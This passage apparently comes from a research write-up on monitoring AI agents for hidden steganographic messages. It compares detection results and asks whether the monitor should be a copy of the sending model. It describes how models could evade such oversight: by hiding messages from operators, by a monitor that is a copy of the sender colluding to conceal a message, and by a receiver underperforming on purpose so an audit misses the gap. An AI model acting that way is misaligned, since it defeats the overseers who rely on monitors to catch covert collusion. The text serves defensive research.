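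This could mean that models are lenient toward their own hidden messages, but the test can't show that because the ordinary answers were not matched to the same requests this time and no other model rated the same texts. Even with an AUC of 0.22, the ratings can still help detect hidden messages. A monitor that treated unusually low ratings as the warning sign would have an AUC of 0.78 on these texts, although that might not hold for a different set of ordinary answers.

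### Access to the model's probabilities

A monitor can also have access to more than the text. In *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026), a classifier that used features of the text separated texts with payloads from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.62, while one that used the model's output scores for every possible next token reached 1.00.

Running a copy of the original model would not provide this access. The researchers had added trained layers to the model to hide the payloads, so a monitor would need the altered model's output scores. The company that hosts an agent could record these, but outsiders usually can't. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* that an organization monitoring another's agents sees only their messages, tool calls and timing, and often not all of those. Ghanem proposes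 a detector for this situation, but its published results are placeholders, so there is no evidence yet on how it would handle same-model and cross-model pairs.

### Should the monitor be a copy of the sender?

The case for using a copy of the pair's model as the monitor is that it shares their habits. If the pair agrees on a code only because they share weights, a third copy has what it needs to work out the same code, while a different model may not. The low success rate in OpenAI's early test, where the overseer and the receiver were the same model, is consistent with this. An operator can also easily ask a copy many times which code it would choose, as one could ask GPT-4.1 for its favorite bird.

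The zero gaps in the coin experiment add little to this case, because any gap between a monitor and receiver that are the same model with identical prompts is noise. In practice, a monitor that is a copy of the receiver will rarely have all the receiver's information. The Sol example suggests that a different model with the right history could well beat a copy with no history, though nobody has tested that directly.

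A monitor that is a copy of the sender also has the sender's weaknesses. If a model is bad at extracting letters from its own texts, a second instance will probably be just as bad at monitoring them. When Claude wrote texts that followed a supplied rule, GPT decoded slightly more of them than Claude did. If the sender has been trained further, as in the coin and cipher experiments, the version available as a monitor may no longer share the habits that would help it decode the sender's messages.

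If the monitor is a copy of the sender, it may also help conceal the message, because a model that hides information from its operators as a sender may do the same as a monitor. The sender could address a message to the monitor as easily as to the receiver. A different model could cooperate too, but the sender would have less reason to expect it.

Finally, a receiver that suspects an audit might deliberately underperform to reduce its gain and hide the gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do convincingly, because a receiver that ignored the message would stand out. It would have to guess how well the monitor will do and aim for the same level. They suggest keeping the monitor's identity secret or using several monitors. A receiver that expects the monitor to be a copy of itself could estimate the right level from its own abilities, which is a good reason to include at least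 one monitor from another developer.
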